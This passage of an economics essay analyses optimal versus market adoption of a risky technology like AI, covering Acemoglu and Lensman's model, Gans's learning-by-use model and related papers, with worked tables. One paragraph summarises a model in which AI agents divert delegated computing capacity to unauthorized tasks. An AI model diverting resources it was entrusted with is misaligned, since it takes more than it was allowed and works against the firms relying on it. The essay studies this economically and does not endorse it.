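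Near that limit, the planner is mostly weighing the very distant future. With growth of 3.8 percent, 82 percent of a stuck sector's discounted damage falls more than a century after the disaster, and 37 percent falls more than five centuries after it. With growth of 2.6 percent, only a quarter falls after the first century. The damage also becomes implausibly large. Suppose 1 percent of sectors are stuck and each does damage equal to three times its output. About 217 years after the two technologies were equally good, the net damage from that 1 percent would exceed everything the other 99 percent produce with the old technology. It is hard to think of a misuse that could keep growing like this without anyone finding a way to stop it, unless it threatened the whole society.

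Changing one assumption at a time shows how fragile the comparison is. Each cell gives the years of first and full adoption.

| Assumption | Growth of 2.6% | Growth of 3.8% |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 18 and 43 | 9 and 59 |
| Discount rate of 5% instead of 4% | 14 and 36 | 7 and 32 |
| Stuck sectors escape after 20 years on average | 8 and 24 | 3 and 15 |
| Damage stays at its initial size | 8 and 21 | 2 and 10 |

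In all three variants, adoption finishes sooner with the faster technology. Raising the discount rate by one percentage point is enough to remove the paradox, because it widens the gap between ρ and the higher growth rate from 0.2 to 1.2 points. Letting stuck sectors escape has a similar effect because the damage no longer extends into the distant future. The planner still adopts gradually in every case, so the argument for gradual adoption is much more robust than the argument that faster growth calls for slower adoption.

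Acemoglu and Lensman themselves analyze the last variant, in which a sector's damage is a fixed amount. The new technology's output must eventually outgrow that damage, so even a sector stuck with the new technology ends up better off than it would have been with the old one. Faster growth makes this happen sooner and raises the gain from adopting now, so it always increases adoption. They justify proportional damage by arguing that misuse draws on the same capabilities as productive use. This seems right for disinformation or cyberattacks, but it is less convincing for their own example of schools, where the harm to students' learning cannot exceed the value of what the students would otherwise have learned.

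### Small damages and uncertain damages

In the abstract of their July 2023 working paper, Acemoglu and Lensman stated that faster growth calls for slower adoption if damages are proportional to the technology's productivity. By November 2023, they had added the condition that the damages be large. Without this condition the result fails, because faster growth raises the value of what a sector that can't stop using the technology still produces, net of damages.

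In the earlier example of a sector whose damage would be half its output, growth of 3.8 percent means the new technology takes 39 years instead of 116 to become worth using even after a disaster. A sector stuck with the technology after a disaster would therefore lose out for less time, so the planner delays adoption by about 2 years instead of eight and a half. If damages across the economy ranged from zero to five times output, the fifth of sectors with the smallest damages should adopt sooner under faster growth, while the rest would adopt on the same dates as before.

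The direction of the growth effect thus depends on how large the damages are. *Dark Speculation* (2025), a paper on methods for analyzing risks from advanced AI, points out that a regulator who uses Acemoglu and Lensman's model must already have some sense of their size, because the model does not cover how to estimate the damages or learn about them. The paper then considers what happens if a planner greatly overestimates the probability or severity of a catastrophe.

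Acemoglu and Lensman have an answer to the worry that the growth result covers only sectors known to be very dangerous. If damages are uncertain, any chance that they are large lengthens the optimal delay, even when expected damages are small. Suppose that the sector above has a 90 percent chance of doing no damage and a 10 percent chance of doing damage worth five times its output, and that nobody will know which until the disaster. Its expected damage is still half its output. The planner now waits about 15 years with growth of 2.6 percent and about 24 years with growth of 3.8 percent. Faster growth again lengthens the delay, even though the sector looks harmless on average, because the planner's loss comes almost entirely from the bad case. But this makes the worry about overestimates worse, since a small and mistaken probability of very large damage is enough to delay a useful technology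 by decades.

### If progress also speeds up safety testing

The fifth assumption may be the most doubtful for a technology that people can use to study its own dangers. Testing its effect requires some care, because λ measures both the danger of a disaster and the speed of learning. With growth of 2.6 percent, doubling λ only where it measures learning would bring full adoption forward from year 43 to year 26, while doubling it only where it measures danger would push it back to year 53. (In the model itself, the two effects always come together.)

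Gans keeps only the learning role. In his version of learning by waiting, λ is the probability that a laboratory finds evidence of harm if the technology is harmful, and he suggests raising this probability as a separate policy. Such tests can be added to Acemoglu and Lensman's model. If a test exposes the danger before any disaster, the planner withdraws the technology everywhere without loss. The adoption rule stays the same, but the belief that the technology is dangerous falls faster when there is no bad news.

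Even fairly weak tests could cancel the growth result. If tests had about a 2.3 percent chance each year of exposing a dangerous technology, full adoption with growth of 3.8 percent would move from year 59 to year 43, the same as for the slower technology. With a 5 percent chance each year, it would come in year 33. There is little evidence on whether faster progress would improve testing this much.

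In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Li Gan (2026) models a developer of advanced AI that divides its computing power among customers, research on stronger models and research on safety. He points out that safety research may become more productive as models improve, but that nobody has measured its productivity in terms of risk. His numerical scenario, which takes its inputs from one forecasting group's judgments, starts from a 75 percent probability of catastrophe over 18 months of rapid progress. He asks when a developer should pause for a year of extra safety research. If the productivity of that research triples over the period and its results stay useful, it is still best to pause at the start. Waiting is better only if early results also lose half their value as models change. In that case, the best pause starts in month 9 and leaves a 27 percent probability of catastrophe,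 compared with 30 percent for an immediate pause. In this scenario, the prospect of more productive safety research is therefore a rather weak reason to hurry.

Gan also separates two sources of danger that a single hazard rate combines. One grows with every month that a model of a given capability is in operation, and the other grows with each step to a stronger model, however long the step takes. Slower progress adds to the first and leaves the second unchanged, unless people use the extra time to learn how to reduce both. Acemoglu and Lensman's λ is fixed per year, so in their model faster progress takes an economy through more steps with no extra risk of disaster. If the hazard rate instead rose in proportion to g_N, it would be 0.073 with growth of 3.8 percent. The planner would then finish in year 47 instead of year 59, because years without a disaster would be more informative. This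 is still later than with the slower technology.

Others disagree about whether safety efforts favor faster or slower progress. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes a case for faster growth based on models in which inventors choose between ordinary and safety technology. If a richer society would spend much more on safety, growing quickly raises the risk in each year but may reduce the number of years spent at risk. Koh and Sanguanmoo stress that rapid scaling can make the danger harder to remove. In an extension of their model, a dangerous technology can become safe as institutions and safety research catch up, but this happens more slowly the further the technology has already scaled. Acemoglu and Lensman themselves accept that faster adoption can become optimal if regulation or something else prevents misuse.

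### What critics have said

Much of the published criticism concerns slow adoption in general, but some of it bears on the growth result. Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, welcomed the working paper on his blog Marginal Revolution in July 2023. He listed considerations that favor speed, including that selective early adoption may help people learn, which Acemoglu and Lensman concede, and that a regulator might make the technology riskier, for example by pushing development into open-source forms that are harder to monitor. The point about regulators is a good objection to a clumsy policy, but it doesn't change what a planner with complete control would choose.

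Cowen's remaining objection, that rival nations with worse safety procedures may go ahead anyway, is harder to answer. It is especially strong for a technology that improves quickly, because falling behind then does more harm. In its report on the working paper, Quartz replied that Chinese developers might not be close to the military uses that critics had in mind. That reply is weaker now, since Gan uses an estimate that the leading country is only four to eight months ahead of its closest rival in AI. There is a better reply within the model. Damages add up across sectors, so a rival's adoption does not reduce the damage that a stuck sector at home would cause, and the adoption rule for that sector stays the same. But the model leaves out any loss from being overtaken, and a planner who expected such a loss would have to add it to the gain from adopting.

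The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *AI Economics Must Avoid The Ethical Mistakes Of Climate Economics* attacks the welfare calculation. The institute, an American free-market think tank, objects that Acemoglu and Lensman's model rests on Frank Ramsey's 1920s framework, which economists also use to estimate the social cost of carbon emissions. This description is only partly accurate, since Ramsey asked how much a society should save and nobody in the model saves anything. Both do have a planner who adds up welfare over an endless future. The growth result is indeed very sensitive to how the planner does this, as the effect of a 5 percent discount rate shows, but gradual adoption is still optimal at that rate.

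## What firms do: the gap in speed and in order

In Acemoglu and Lensman's equilibrium, each sector has one firm, which decides when to adopt the new technology. The firm has the same information and discount rate as the planner, and it keeps all its sector's output as profit. It differs from the planner only in the damages it counts after a disaster. The planner counts the social damages that the sector causes, δ_i Q_N a year, while the firm counts only the private damages that it bears itself, γ_i Q_N a year.

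### The firm's problem

Let Π_i be the value of firm i before a disaster and Φ_i its value afterwards. By the same reasoning as for the planner,

ρΠ_i = max { Y_i + μλ[E(Φ_i | x_i) − Π_i] } + dΠ_i/dt,

ρΦ_i = max { Y_i − x_i γ_i Q_N } + dΦ_i/dt.

The firm should therefore adopt when

α_i Q_N − Q_O > μλη_i [ Q_O/(ρ − g_O) + (γ_i − α_i)Q_N/(ρ − g_N) ].

This is the planner's rule with γ_i in place of δ_i. The firm ignores an expected annual loss of μλη_i(δ_i − γ_i)Q_N/(ρ − g_N).

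In year 31 of the baseline, a social media company with output of 100 under the old technology would produce 20.4 more a year by adopting the new one. With social damages of 5, the expected loss to society is 49.6 a year, so the planner waits. If the company's private damages are only 2.24, its own expected loss is 19.7 a year, and it adopts.

Other models produce excess adoption in the same way. In *Predictive Assistance and the Temporal Dynamics of Exploratory Compression* (2026), reliance on AI can erode people's ability to handle unfamiliar problems, and private users adopt too much because they put less weight on that loss than society does. Such results follow almost directly from the assumption that those who decide whether to adopt bear only part of the harm. The more interesting questions are how early firms adopt and which adopt first.

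### Adopting too early

Damages are positively affiliated if sectors with higher social damages also have higher private damages, so that γ = κ(δ) for some increasing function κ. If α and η are also the same in every sector, firms adopt in the planner's order and differ from the planner only in speed. Each firm may adopt years before the planner would want it to.

Acemoglu and Lensman illustrate this with γ = √δ. A sector with social damages of 1 bears all the harm it causes, while one with damages of 5 bears 45 percent of it. A firm adopts when √δ is below the damage threshold L, which means δ is below L². In year 30, L is 2.16 and L² is 4.67. Damages are spread evenly from 1 to 5, so (4.67 − 1)/4, or 92 percent, of firms have adopted, compared with 29 percent of sectors on the planner's path. The table gives the share of sectors using the new technology if no disaster occurs.

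| Year | Planner, growth of 2.6% | Firms, growth of 2.6% | Planner, growth of 3.8% | Firms, growth of 3.8% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3% | 7% | 5% | 12% |
| 25 | 14% | 36% | 9% | 22% |
| 30 | 29% | 92% | 14% | 37% |
| 35 | 50% | 100% | 21% | 60% |
| 40 | 78% | 100% | 30% | 97% |
| All sectors | Year 43 | Year 31 | Year 59 | Year 40 |

With growth of 2.6 percent, the first firms adopt in year 18, when the planner would want them to, because they bear all the harm they cause. The rest follow within about 12 years instead of the 25 the planner would choose. The hospital adopts on time, the bank about seven years early and the social media company about 13 years early.

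Like the planner, and for the same reason, firms adopt more slowly when the technology grows faster, reaching full adoption about ten years later. Acemoglu and Lensman prove that equilibrium adoption, like the planner's, falls to zero as g_N approaches the discount rate. This result requires the important assumption that private damages are at least as large as output.

The square root also makes equilibrium adoption accelerate more sharply. The highest social damages among adopting firms, L², rise 2L times as fast as the planner's threshold, or about three times as fast in year 25 and four times in year 30. Yu, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms*, scored the annual reports of large American companies and found that the share using AI in production or more deeply rose from 5 percent in 2022 to 21 percent in 2025. They found slow but accelerating adoption outside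 the technology sector, and they cite Acemoglu and Lensman's result that optimal adoption starts slowly and then accelerates. Equilibrium adoption does too, so an accelerating curve is not evidence that firms are following the planner's path.

Acemoglu and Lensman offer no evidence for the square root, and the size of the gap depends on it. If firms instead bore all damages up to the value of their output and half of anything beyond it, private damages would run from 1 to 3. The equilibrium share would then be exactly twice the planner's until year 35, when every firm would have adopted. In year 30 the equilibrium share would be 58 percent, rather than the 92 percent under the square root.

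### What early adoption costs

Only the sectors that have adopted in equilibrium but not on the planner's path contribute to the welfare loss. Rearranging the planner's rule gives the net expected cost of having such a sector on the new technology for a year:

μλη Q_N (δ_i − L)/(ρ − g_N).

This loss is net of the extra output that the sector produces. It is zero for a sector at the planner's threshold and rises in proportion to the sector's distance above the threshold.

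To find the total loss, add up this cost over all early adopters at each date, multiply by e^(−ρt) to discount it and by the probability that no disaster has struck yet, and integrate over time. That probability is

S(t) = 1 − μ(0) + μ(0)e^(−λt),

which falls from 1 toward 0.8 in the baseline. (The welfare integral in Acemoglu and Lensman's online appendix leaves out S(t). Their proof survives, because S(t) is always positive, but the omission would overstate the loss calculated here by nearly a fifth.)

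In year 30 of the square-root example, 63 percent of sectors are early adopters. If the whole economy would produce 100 with the old technology, these sectors add 12.4 a year to output and 21.3 a year to expected losses, a net loss of 8.9. Over the whole path, the loss has a present value of about 34, with first-year output set to 100. The new technology is worth about 1,390 on the planner's path, so letting firms decide loses only about 2 percent of that value.

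The average loss is small because a disaster has only about a 6 percent chance of striking between years 18 and 43, when the two paths differ. But a disaster in that period would be far worse in equilibrium. If it struck in year 30, annual output net of damage would fall to about 75 on the planner's path and to about −47 in equilibrium. The gap would therefore matter more to a risk-averse planner than the average loss suggests.

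With growth of 3.8 percent, the same calculation gives a loss of about 350, ten times as large. But this figure depends on the distant future as heavily as the growth result does, and is just as fragile.

### The wrong sectors first

Sectors with higher social damages do not necessarily have higher private damages. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of profitable disinformation on social media. Damages are negatively affiliated if sectors with higher social damages have lower private ones. Firms then adopt in exactly the reverse of the planner's order, as well as at a different speed.

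As an example with new figures, suppose the hospital, the bank and the social media company have social damages of 2.5, 3.5 and 5. In economy A, their private damages are 1.2, 1.8 and 2.4, which is the same order as their social damages. In economy B, the hospital's and the social media company's private damages are swapped, giving 2.4, 1.8 and 1.2. The table uses the baseline parameters and shows losses as present values, with each sector's first-year output set to 100.

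| Sector | Planner adopts (year) | Firm adopts in A (year) | Loss in A | Firm adopts in B (year) | Loss in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital | 32.3 | 20.9 | 60 | 31.6 | 0 |
| Bank | 37.5 | 27.2 | 50 | 27.2 | 50 |
| Social media company | 43.1 | 31.6 | 60 | 20.9 | 300 |
| Total | | | 170 | | 350 |

The number of sectors that have adopted is the same in both economies throughout, with one having switched by year 21, two by year 28 and all three by year 32. But the loss is twice as large in economy B, where the most harmful sector adopts 22 years too early.

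Acemoglu and Lensman warn that an equilibrium can be inefficient even if its adoption curve is similar to the planner's. In their model, private damages never exceed social damages, so no firm adopts later than the planner would want. At any time, every sector that the planner would have using the technology is therefore already using it. If the number of adopting sectors were exactly the same in both cases, the sectors would be the same too. But if the equilibrium has even a few more, those extra adopters may be the most harmful sectors in the economy.

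Equal numbers of adopting sectors become misleading once something holds all firms back. A uniform charge on use could slow economy B until only one sector had adopted by year 35, the same number as under the planner. But that sector would be the social media company, not the hospital that the planner would have chosen.

The example requires a hospital more harmful than the one in the baseline, where the lowest social damages equal output, or 1. Firms in the least harmful baseline sector cannot bear damages of more than 1, and Acemoglu and Lensman's main equilibrium results require every firm to bear at least 1. The most harmful sectors therefore cannot bear less than the least harmful one. Under these conditions, firms cannot exactly reverse the planner's order across the whole baseline range, although they can still adopt in a badly wrong order.

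Yu and colleagues find that 62 percent of technology firms in the S&P 500 used AI in production or more deeply in 2025, against 21 percent of all firms in the index. They also cite a US Census Bureau survey from March 2026 in which the information sector had the highest rate of AI use, at 45 percent. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts how vulnerable 14 sectors are to various risks from AI. The experts put information, national security and finance near the top, and accommodation and agriculture lower. If vulnerability were the same as social damages, one of the most dangerous sectors would be adopting first, and the order of adoption would be wrong.

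But the experts rated the harm a sector would suffer, whoever caused it, not the harm its own use of AI would do. The new technology may also suit information firms best, in which case even the planner might let some of them adopt early. The two studies give reason to suspect a gap in order but cannot establish one.

### When the harm costs the firm little

The equilibrium figures for the square-root example and for economies A and B all assume that γ_i is at least α_i. This means that after a disaster, the harm to each firm from using the new technology would be at least as large as the output it produced, so every firm that could stop using it would do so voluntarily.

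This is hard to reconcile with a platform that profits from disinformation. Such a platform may bear almost none of the harm, or its private damages may even be negative. The OECD's *Meta's AI Ad Systems Enable Widespread Scam and Illegal Ads* (2025) describes internal documents showing that Meta's systems blocked ads only at 95 percent certainty of fraud, and that scam and illegal ads brought in up to 10 percent of the company's annual revenue. According to Euronews' *Banned but still paid* (2026), Facebook pages that fact-checkers had flagged more than ten times for fake content still earned money. A platform may eventually face fines or lose users because of such harm, but these cases give little reason to think that the losses would exceed everything the technology produces for it.

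On the baseline's scale, the three adopters in the original example have private damages of 0.83, 1.83 and 0.33, so only the bank meets the condition. The more general rule in Acemoglu and Lensman's appendix gives these dates.

| Adopter | Social damages δ | Private damages γ | Planner adopts | Firm adopts | Firm resumes use after a disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital | 1 | 0.83 | Year 18 | Year 15 | Year 299 |
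| Bank | 2.33 | 1.83 | Year 31 | Year 27 | Never |
| Social media company | 5 | 0.33 | Year 43 | Year 5 | Year 68 |

The social media company now adopts first instead of last, 38 years too early. The last column shows a further inefficiency, which arises after the disaster. A firm that can return to the old technology uses it only until (α − γ)Q_N exceeds Q_O. For the social media company, this happens in year 68, when the new technology produces 50 percent more than the old one. If the old technology would produce 100 at that date, the new one produces 150 and does damage of 750, of which the company bears 50. The company breaks even by switching back to the new technology, and soon gains from it, while society loses heavily. If the disaster came after year 68, the company would not stop using the new technology at all.

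The planner can let a sector adopt early if adoption there is reversible, but a firm that bears little of the harm may carry on even if it is able to stop. Early adoption by such firms is safe only if somebody can make them stop.

The reassuring result that firms also slow down when the technology improves quickly does not hold for the firms that cause the most concern. With growth of 3.8 percent, the social media company adopts within the first year, while the planner waits until year 59, so the gap widens from 38 years to about 58. The company no longer shares the planner's reason for caution, because even if it were stuck with the technology after a disaster, its output would exceed its private damages, and faster growth would widen that margin more quickly.

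### Rivals and prices

In this model, a firm's best choice doesn't depend on what other firms do, so the equilibrium is a set of separate decisions, with no racing or imitation. This follows from the simplifying assumptions that one firm represents each sector and that sectors don't trade with one another.

Real sectors contain rivals, which probably widens the gap. If a disaster destroyed the public's trust in hospitals, a firm that owned them all would bear the whole loss, while each of ten equal rivals would count only a tenth of it. Rivals may also rush to be first. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race between two developers in which a catastrophe ruins both. The leader deploys too early even if it counts its own ruin in full, because it ignores the follower's ruin, which the planner counts.

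Spillovers delay adoption and could even make firms adopt later than the planner would want, but the model rules them out by assuming that each firm captures all its output.

The direction of price effects is harder to determine. Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, models firms that delegate computing capacity to AI agents, which may divert some of it to an unauthorized task. The more capacity the agents divert in total, the more likely a loss that hits the whole economy. In a single-sector economy, firms install too much AI capacity under certain conditions, as the externality would suggest.

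With two sectors, the result can reverse. The sectors in Pinter's numerical example can be thought of as software and devices, with final production needing both. More AI capacity in the device sector increases device production and diversion there. Software becomes relatively scarce and its price rises, so the AI agents in software firms divert less and do more useful work. Total diversion falls, and society would gain from more AI capacity in the device sector than the market provides. A small charge on capacity raises welfare in one sector and lowers it in the other.

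This constructed example concerns the amount of capacity, not the date of adoption, and the effect disappears when buyers can easily substitute one good for the other. Still, it shows that when prices link sectors, a regulator cannot conclude that a sector is using too much of a technology just because that use harms others, though Acemoglu and Lensman's model makes that inference easy.

### How far a firm's own exposure restrains it

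Firms that ignore some of the harm may still be quite cautious. Choi (2026), in *The Security Cost of Intelligence*, studies a single firm that chooses how broadly to deploy AI and how much to spend on protecting it from attack. Write n for deployment, s for security spending, c for the AI's capability, r for the firm's organizational readiness and l for the severity of a breach. (Choi uses other letters, some of which mean something else in Acemoglu and Lensman's model.) The firm's profit is

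(c + r)n − n²/2 − [n/(n + s)] · lcn − s.

The first two terms are the productive benefit of deployment, net of rising organizational costs. The third is the probability of a breach multiplied by the loss, which rises with capability because Choi assumes that firms give more capable systems wider access to data and more authority to act. When lc is greater than 1, the firm spends n(√(lc) − 1) on security and chooses deployment of

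n = c + r + 1 − 2√(lc).

Without any risk, the firm would choose c + r. Choi calls the difference, 2√(lc) − 1, the security discount. It is the amount by which the firm holds back in its own interest.

If customers, partners and others lose e units for every unit the firm loses in a breach, a planner who also controls security spending behaves exactly like a firm facing losses of (1 + e)l instead of l. Choi bases l on IBM's figures for the average cost of a data breach in each industry, sets c and r to 2, and picks values of e for illustration. The last column applies the planner's formula to these values.

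| Industry | Severity l | External loss e | Deployment without risk | Firm's choice | Planner's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | 0.71 | 0.3 | 4 | 2.62 | 2.28 |
| Industrial | 1.14 | 0.5 | 4 | 1.98 | 1.30 |
| Financial services | 1.25 | 1.0 | 4 | 1.84 | 0.53 |
| Healthcare | 2.00 | 1.5 | 4 | 1.00 | 0 |

Firms deploy too much in every industry, but concern for their own losses leads them to close between 62 and 80 percent of the gap between the no-risk level and the planner's level. If a regulator could limit deployment but not control security spending, the best level in the first three industries would be slightly below the planner's, because firms spend too little on protecting others.

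In Acemoglu and Lensman's square-root example, a firm that ignored the danger would adopt as soon as the new technology was better, right after year 0. The social media company waits until year 31, about 70 percent of the planner's 43-year delay. With private damages of 0.33, it waits only 5 years, or about 11 percent of the planner's delay. A firm's own exposure is a good substitute for the planner's caution when the firm also suffers from the harm, as a bank does when attackers steal its data, but a poor one when the harm falls on public debate.

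Choi's table also shows no gap in order, since the firms and the planner both deploy the most in retail and the least in healthcare, with the same ranking in between. This result depends on the chosen values of e, which rise with the firms' own losses, and Choi has no data on how much of a breach's cost falls on outsiders. The model is also static, so nobody becomes more confident as years pass without a disaster, and it leaves out competition between firms. Choi notes that competition could push firms to adopt systems they would reject if they were alone in the market, which would weaken the restraint shown in the table.

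## Learning about the danger by waiting and by using

In Acemoglu and Lensman's baseline, the planner becomes more confident that the technology is safe after 18 years without a disaster, even though no sector uses it. If only use could reveal the danger, the planner would still see a 20 percent chance that the technology is dangerous, however long the planner waited.

Gans bases his criticism of slow adoption on this point. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, a summary of his work for general readers, says that a pause makes sense only if people can learn about the harms during it. He doubts they can for misinformation, disruption to education or the replacement of workers. Researchers can test a drug in a laboratory because it acts in much the same way outside, but they can't easily test how students, teachers and employers will change their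 behavior once everyone has a new technology.

### Full, half or no adoption

Gans's model has two periods, the second discounted by a factor β. In the first, the planner chooses a level of adoption x between 0 and 1. Each unit of adoption brings a benefit b and, if the technology is harmful, damage d, which is larger than b. The planner initially believes the technology is harmful with probability μ. If it is harmful, a signal reveals this at the end of the first period with probability x, so full adoption is certain to expose it. A safe technology never produces the signal, so if no signal arrives, the planner's belief that the technology is harmful falls to μ(1 − x)/(1 − μx).

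Suppose b is 1, d is 4 and μ is 25 percent. Expected damage then equals the benefit, so first-period adoption has an expected net value of zero, and the planner should consider only how it affects the second period.

If adoption is reversible, the planner withdraws the technology after a signal and otherwise adopts it everywhere. With probability 0.75 the technology is safe and yields 1. With probability 0.25(1 − x) it is harmful but no signal has arrived, and it yields 1 − 4 = −3. The expected value of the second period is

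0.75 − 0.75(1 − x) = 0.75x,

so the planner should adopt fully at once.

If adoption is irreversible, the planner must keep the first-period adopters even after a signal. With probability 0.25x the signal arrives, and the x units already in place lose 3 each. The expected value falls to

0.75x − 0.75x² = 0.75x(1 − x),

which is highest when x is exactly one half. More use makes a warning more likely but leaves less of the economy free to act on it.

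Now suppose that learning takes only time, so λ is again the probability that a laboratory exposes a harmful technology, whatever the level of adoption. With irreversible adoption, the expected value is 0.75λ(1 − x), so the planner should wait. With reversible adoption, it is 0.75λ for every x, so learning gives the planner no reason to adopt faster or slower. The table shows the value of the second period, before discounting, for λ = 0.5.

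| First-period adoption | Use reveals harm, reversible | Use reveals harm, irreversible | Time reveals harm, irreversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 0.38 |
| 25% | 0.19 | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| 50% | 0.38 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 75% | 0.56 | 0.14 | 0.09 |
| 100% | 0.75 | 0 | 0 |

The planner should adopt the technology everywhere, in half the economy or nowhere, depending on the column, even though the benefit, the damage and the odds are the same in all three. When adoption is irreversible, waiting for laboratory results is worth more than the best market trial as long as the laboratory has more than a one-in-four chance of detecting the harm if the technology is harmful.

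### Optimists and pessimists

For other beliefs, the planner must also count the first period. With reversible adoption and learning by use, full adoption is best when

μ ≤ (1 + β)b/(d + βb),

and above that belief the planner should not adopt at all. With irreversible adoption, the best trial is

x = 1/2 + (b − μd)/[2βμ(d − b)],

or full adoption if the formula gives more than 1. (The January 2024 draft of Gans's paper prints different versions of both formulas, which do not follow from its own payoffs. His qualitative results hold with the corrected ones.) A pessimistic planner must also check that the trial is worth more than doing nothing. The next table keeps b at 1 and d at 4, sets β to 0.96 and again gives the laboratory an even chance.

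| Initial belief | No learning | Use, reversible | Use, irreversible | Time, irreversible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 20% | 100% | 100% | 67% | 0% |
| 28% | 0% | 100% | 43% | 0% |
| 35% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 45% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The prospect of learning can lower or raise the planner's adoption, depending on the planner's initial belief about the danger. A planner who puts the probability that the technology is harmful at 20 percent and expects to learn nothing would adopt it everywhere. If use reveals harm and adoption is irreversible, the same planner keeps it out of a third of the economy in case it proves harmful. At 28 percent, a planner who expects to learn nothing would not adopt it at all, but learning by use justifies a trial in 43 percent of the economy.

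The pessimist has only a weak reason to experiment when adoption is irreversible. That reason disappears at a belief of about 29 percent, only slightly above the 25 percent at which the technology would break even without learning. When adoption is reversible, the reason remains until almost 40 percent, so most of the case for faster adoption in this example comes from reversibility. In the published article, Gans concludes that learning by use generally favors faster adoption, and more strongly if adoption is reversible.

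If better defenses against misinformation halve d, a warning is worth less because it prevents less damage, so Gans describes mitigation as a substitute for learning by use. But mitigation also reduces the harm from the trial itself, and this effect is larger. When d is 2 instead of 4, the planner adopts at beliefs up to 66 percent in the reversible case. Gans also recommends public support for alternative AI designs, since a warning is of little use if the dominant design has no workable replacement.

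### Firms that wait for others to find out

When a firm's use of the technology reveals a danger, everyone learns about it, including firms that have not adopted. The firm bears the risk of the trial, but all the others benefit from the result. This information externality works in the opposite direction from the harm to others that firms ignore.

Suppose that many small firms replace Gans's planner and that each bears all the harm it causes. Adoption is irreversible and the belief is 25 percent. A firm expects to gain nothing by adopting now. If a share x of the others adopt, a firm that waits expects 0.75x in the second period, because it can stay out if the news is bad. Every firm therefore prefers to let others go first, so nobody adopts or learns about the danger, although the planner would have half of them adopt. With a belief of 20 percent, 35 percent of firms adopt, compared with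 the planner's 67 percent. Whenever only some firms adopt, the planner's level is exactly halfway between the equilibrium and full adoption.

Now let firms bear only part of the harm. With a belief of 25 percent, the planner still wants half of them to adopt.

| Share of the harm that firms bear | Firms that adopt in the first period |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0% |
| 88% | 21% |
| 76% | 50% |
| 63% or less | 100% |

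Firms that bear about three quarters of the harm happen to choose the planner's level, because the two externalities cancel. They adopt too slowly if they bear more and too fast if they bear less. In Acemoglu and Lensman's equilibrium, by contrast, firms never adopt too late, because no firm learns anything from another's use. If use is what reveals the danger, a regulator who sees that firms ignore some of the harm can't infer from that alone that adoption is too fast.

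Keller and Rady study the same problem when firms can return to the old equipment at any time. Bad new equipment breaks down at random, and each breakdown costs the firm using it a fixed sum. In their simplest case, good equipment never breaks down, so a single breakdown shows everyone that the new equipment is bad. In their numerical example, two firms pay 2 per period for the old equipment. Good new equipment costs nothing to run, while bad new equipment breaks down once per period on average, at a cost of 8 each time. Firms discount the future heavily, at a rate of 1 per period. Their formulas give the following limits.

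| Who decides | Full use up to a belief of | Some use up to a belief of |
|---|---|---|
| A firm that considers only current costs | 25% | 25% |
| A single firm with nobody to learn from | 40% | 40% |
| Two firms in the symmetric equilibrium | 33% | 46% |
| A planner for both firms | 50% | 50% |

When the new equipment is believed to have a 40 percent chance of being bad, the planner would have both firms use only it, while in equilibrium each uses it for 29 percent of its operations. Free-riding has a smaller effect on expected costs, which would be 20 percent lower than with the safe equipment under the planner and are about 17 percent lower in equilibrium.

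The table also shows that a firm can be more willing to try the new equipment when another firm might test it too. A single firm would not use it at a belief above 40 percent, but two firms start at 46 percent. Each knows that a trial without an accident will make the other confident enough to share in the testing. Keller and Rady also construct an equilibrium in which one firm does the early, riskier testing and the other takes over once the outlook has improved. In that equilibrium, the firm that waited ends up worse off than the one that went first.

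### When adopters can't turn back

*Gradual learning from incremental actions* (Laiho, Murto and Salmi, 2025) combines this free-riding with irreversible adoption. Each adopter produces a stream of noisy public evidence, so learning speeds up as more firms adopt. A planner must weigh the faster learning that early adoption gives later firms against the better-informed decision a firm can make by waiting. Of these two effects, individual firms consider only the second.

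Let q be the share of firms that have already adopted, σ the amount of noise in the evidence and r the discount rate. The next firm in line gains G if the technology is good and loses ℓ if it is bad. In equilibrium it adopts once its confidence that the technology is good reaches

mℓ/[(m − 1)G + mℓ], where m = ½[1 + √(1 + 8rσ²/q)].

If nobody expected to learn, the required confidence would be only ℓ/(G + ℓ). In one numerical example, firms adopt in order of their gains, G is 1 − q, ℓ is 0.5, r is 10 percent and σ is 0.5.

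| Share already using the technology | Confidence required without learning | Confidence required in equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 34% | 44% |
| 10% | 36% | 67% |
| 25% | 40% | 82% |
| 50% | 50% | 92% |

Laiho and colleagues prove that the planner never requires more confidence than firms do in equilibrium. At first the planner requires even less than it would without learning, because the earliest adopters inform almost the whole economy. Later, when few firms remain to benefit, the planner is more cautious than it would be without learning.

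Better evidence does little to speed up learning in equilibrium. At even odds, half the firms in the example would adopt if nobody expected to learn, but in equilibrium only 2.3 percent do. Halving the noise lowers that share to 0.6 percent because waiting for others becomes more attractive. Each adopter then provides about four times as much information, but only about a quarter as many firms adopt, so society learns at almost the same speed. Under the planner, learning becomes arbitrarily fast as the noise disappears. The market may therefore waste the most information when a technology's dangers are easy to detect in use.

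The planner learns faster than the market but accepts a higher risk that a bad technology will spread widely and permanently. Even in the more cautious market equilibrium, if beliefs start at even odds, a bad technology has a 48 percent chance of ending up permanently in more than a tenth of firms and an 8 percent chance of ending up in more than half. Because adopters in this model bear all the losses, the planner is only weighing some firms' losses against other firms' gains. If the technology also harmed outsiders, the planner would require more confidence in it and could become more cautious than the market.

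### Learning in both ways at once

Most technologies teach people something while they wait and something else when they use them. Adding a laboratory to the half-adoption example shows how the two interact. If the laboratory and the market find harm independently, the best irreversible trial, with b = 1, d = 4 and μ = 25 percent, is

x = 1/2 − λ/[2(1 − λ)].

It is one half with no laboratory, one third when the laboratory has a one in four chance of exposing the harm, and zero once that chance reaches one half. The planner can therefore choose to wait even if laboratories may miss some harms.

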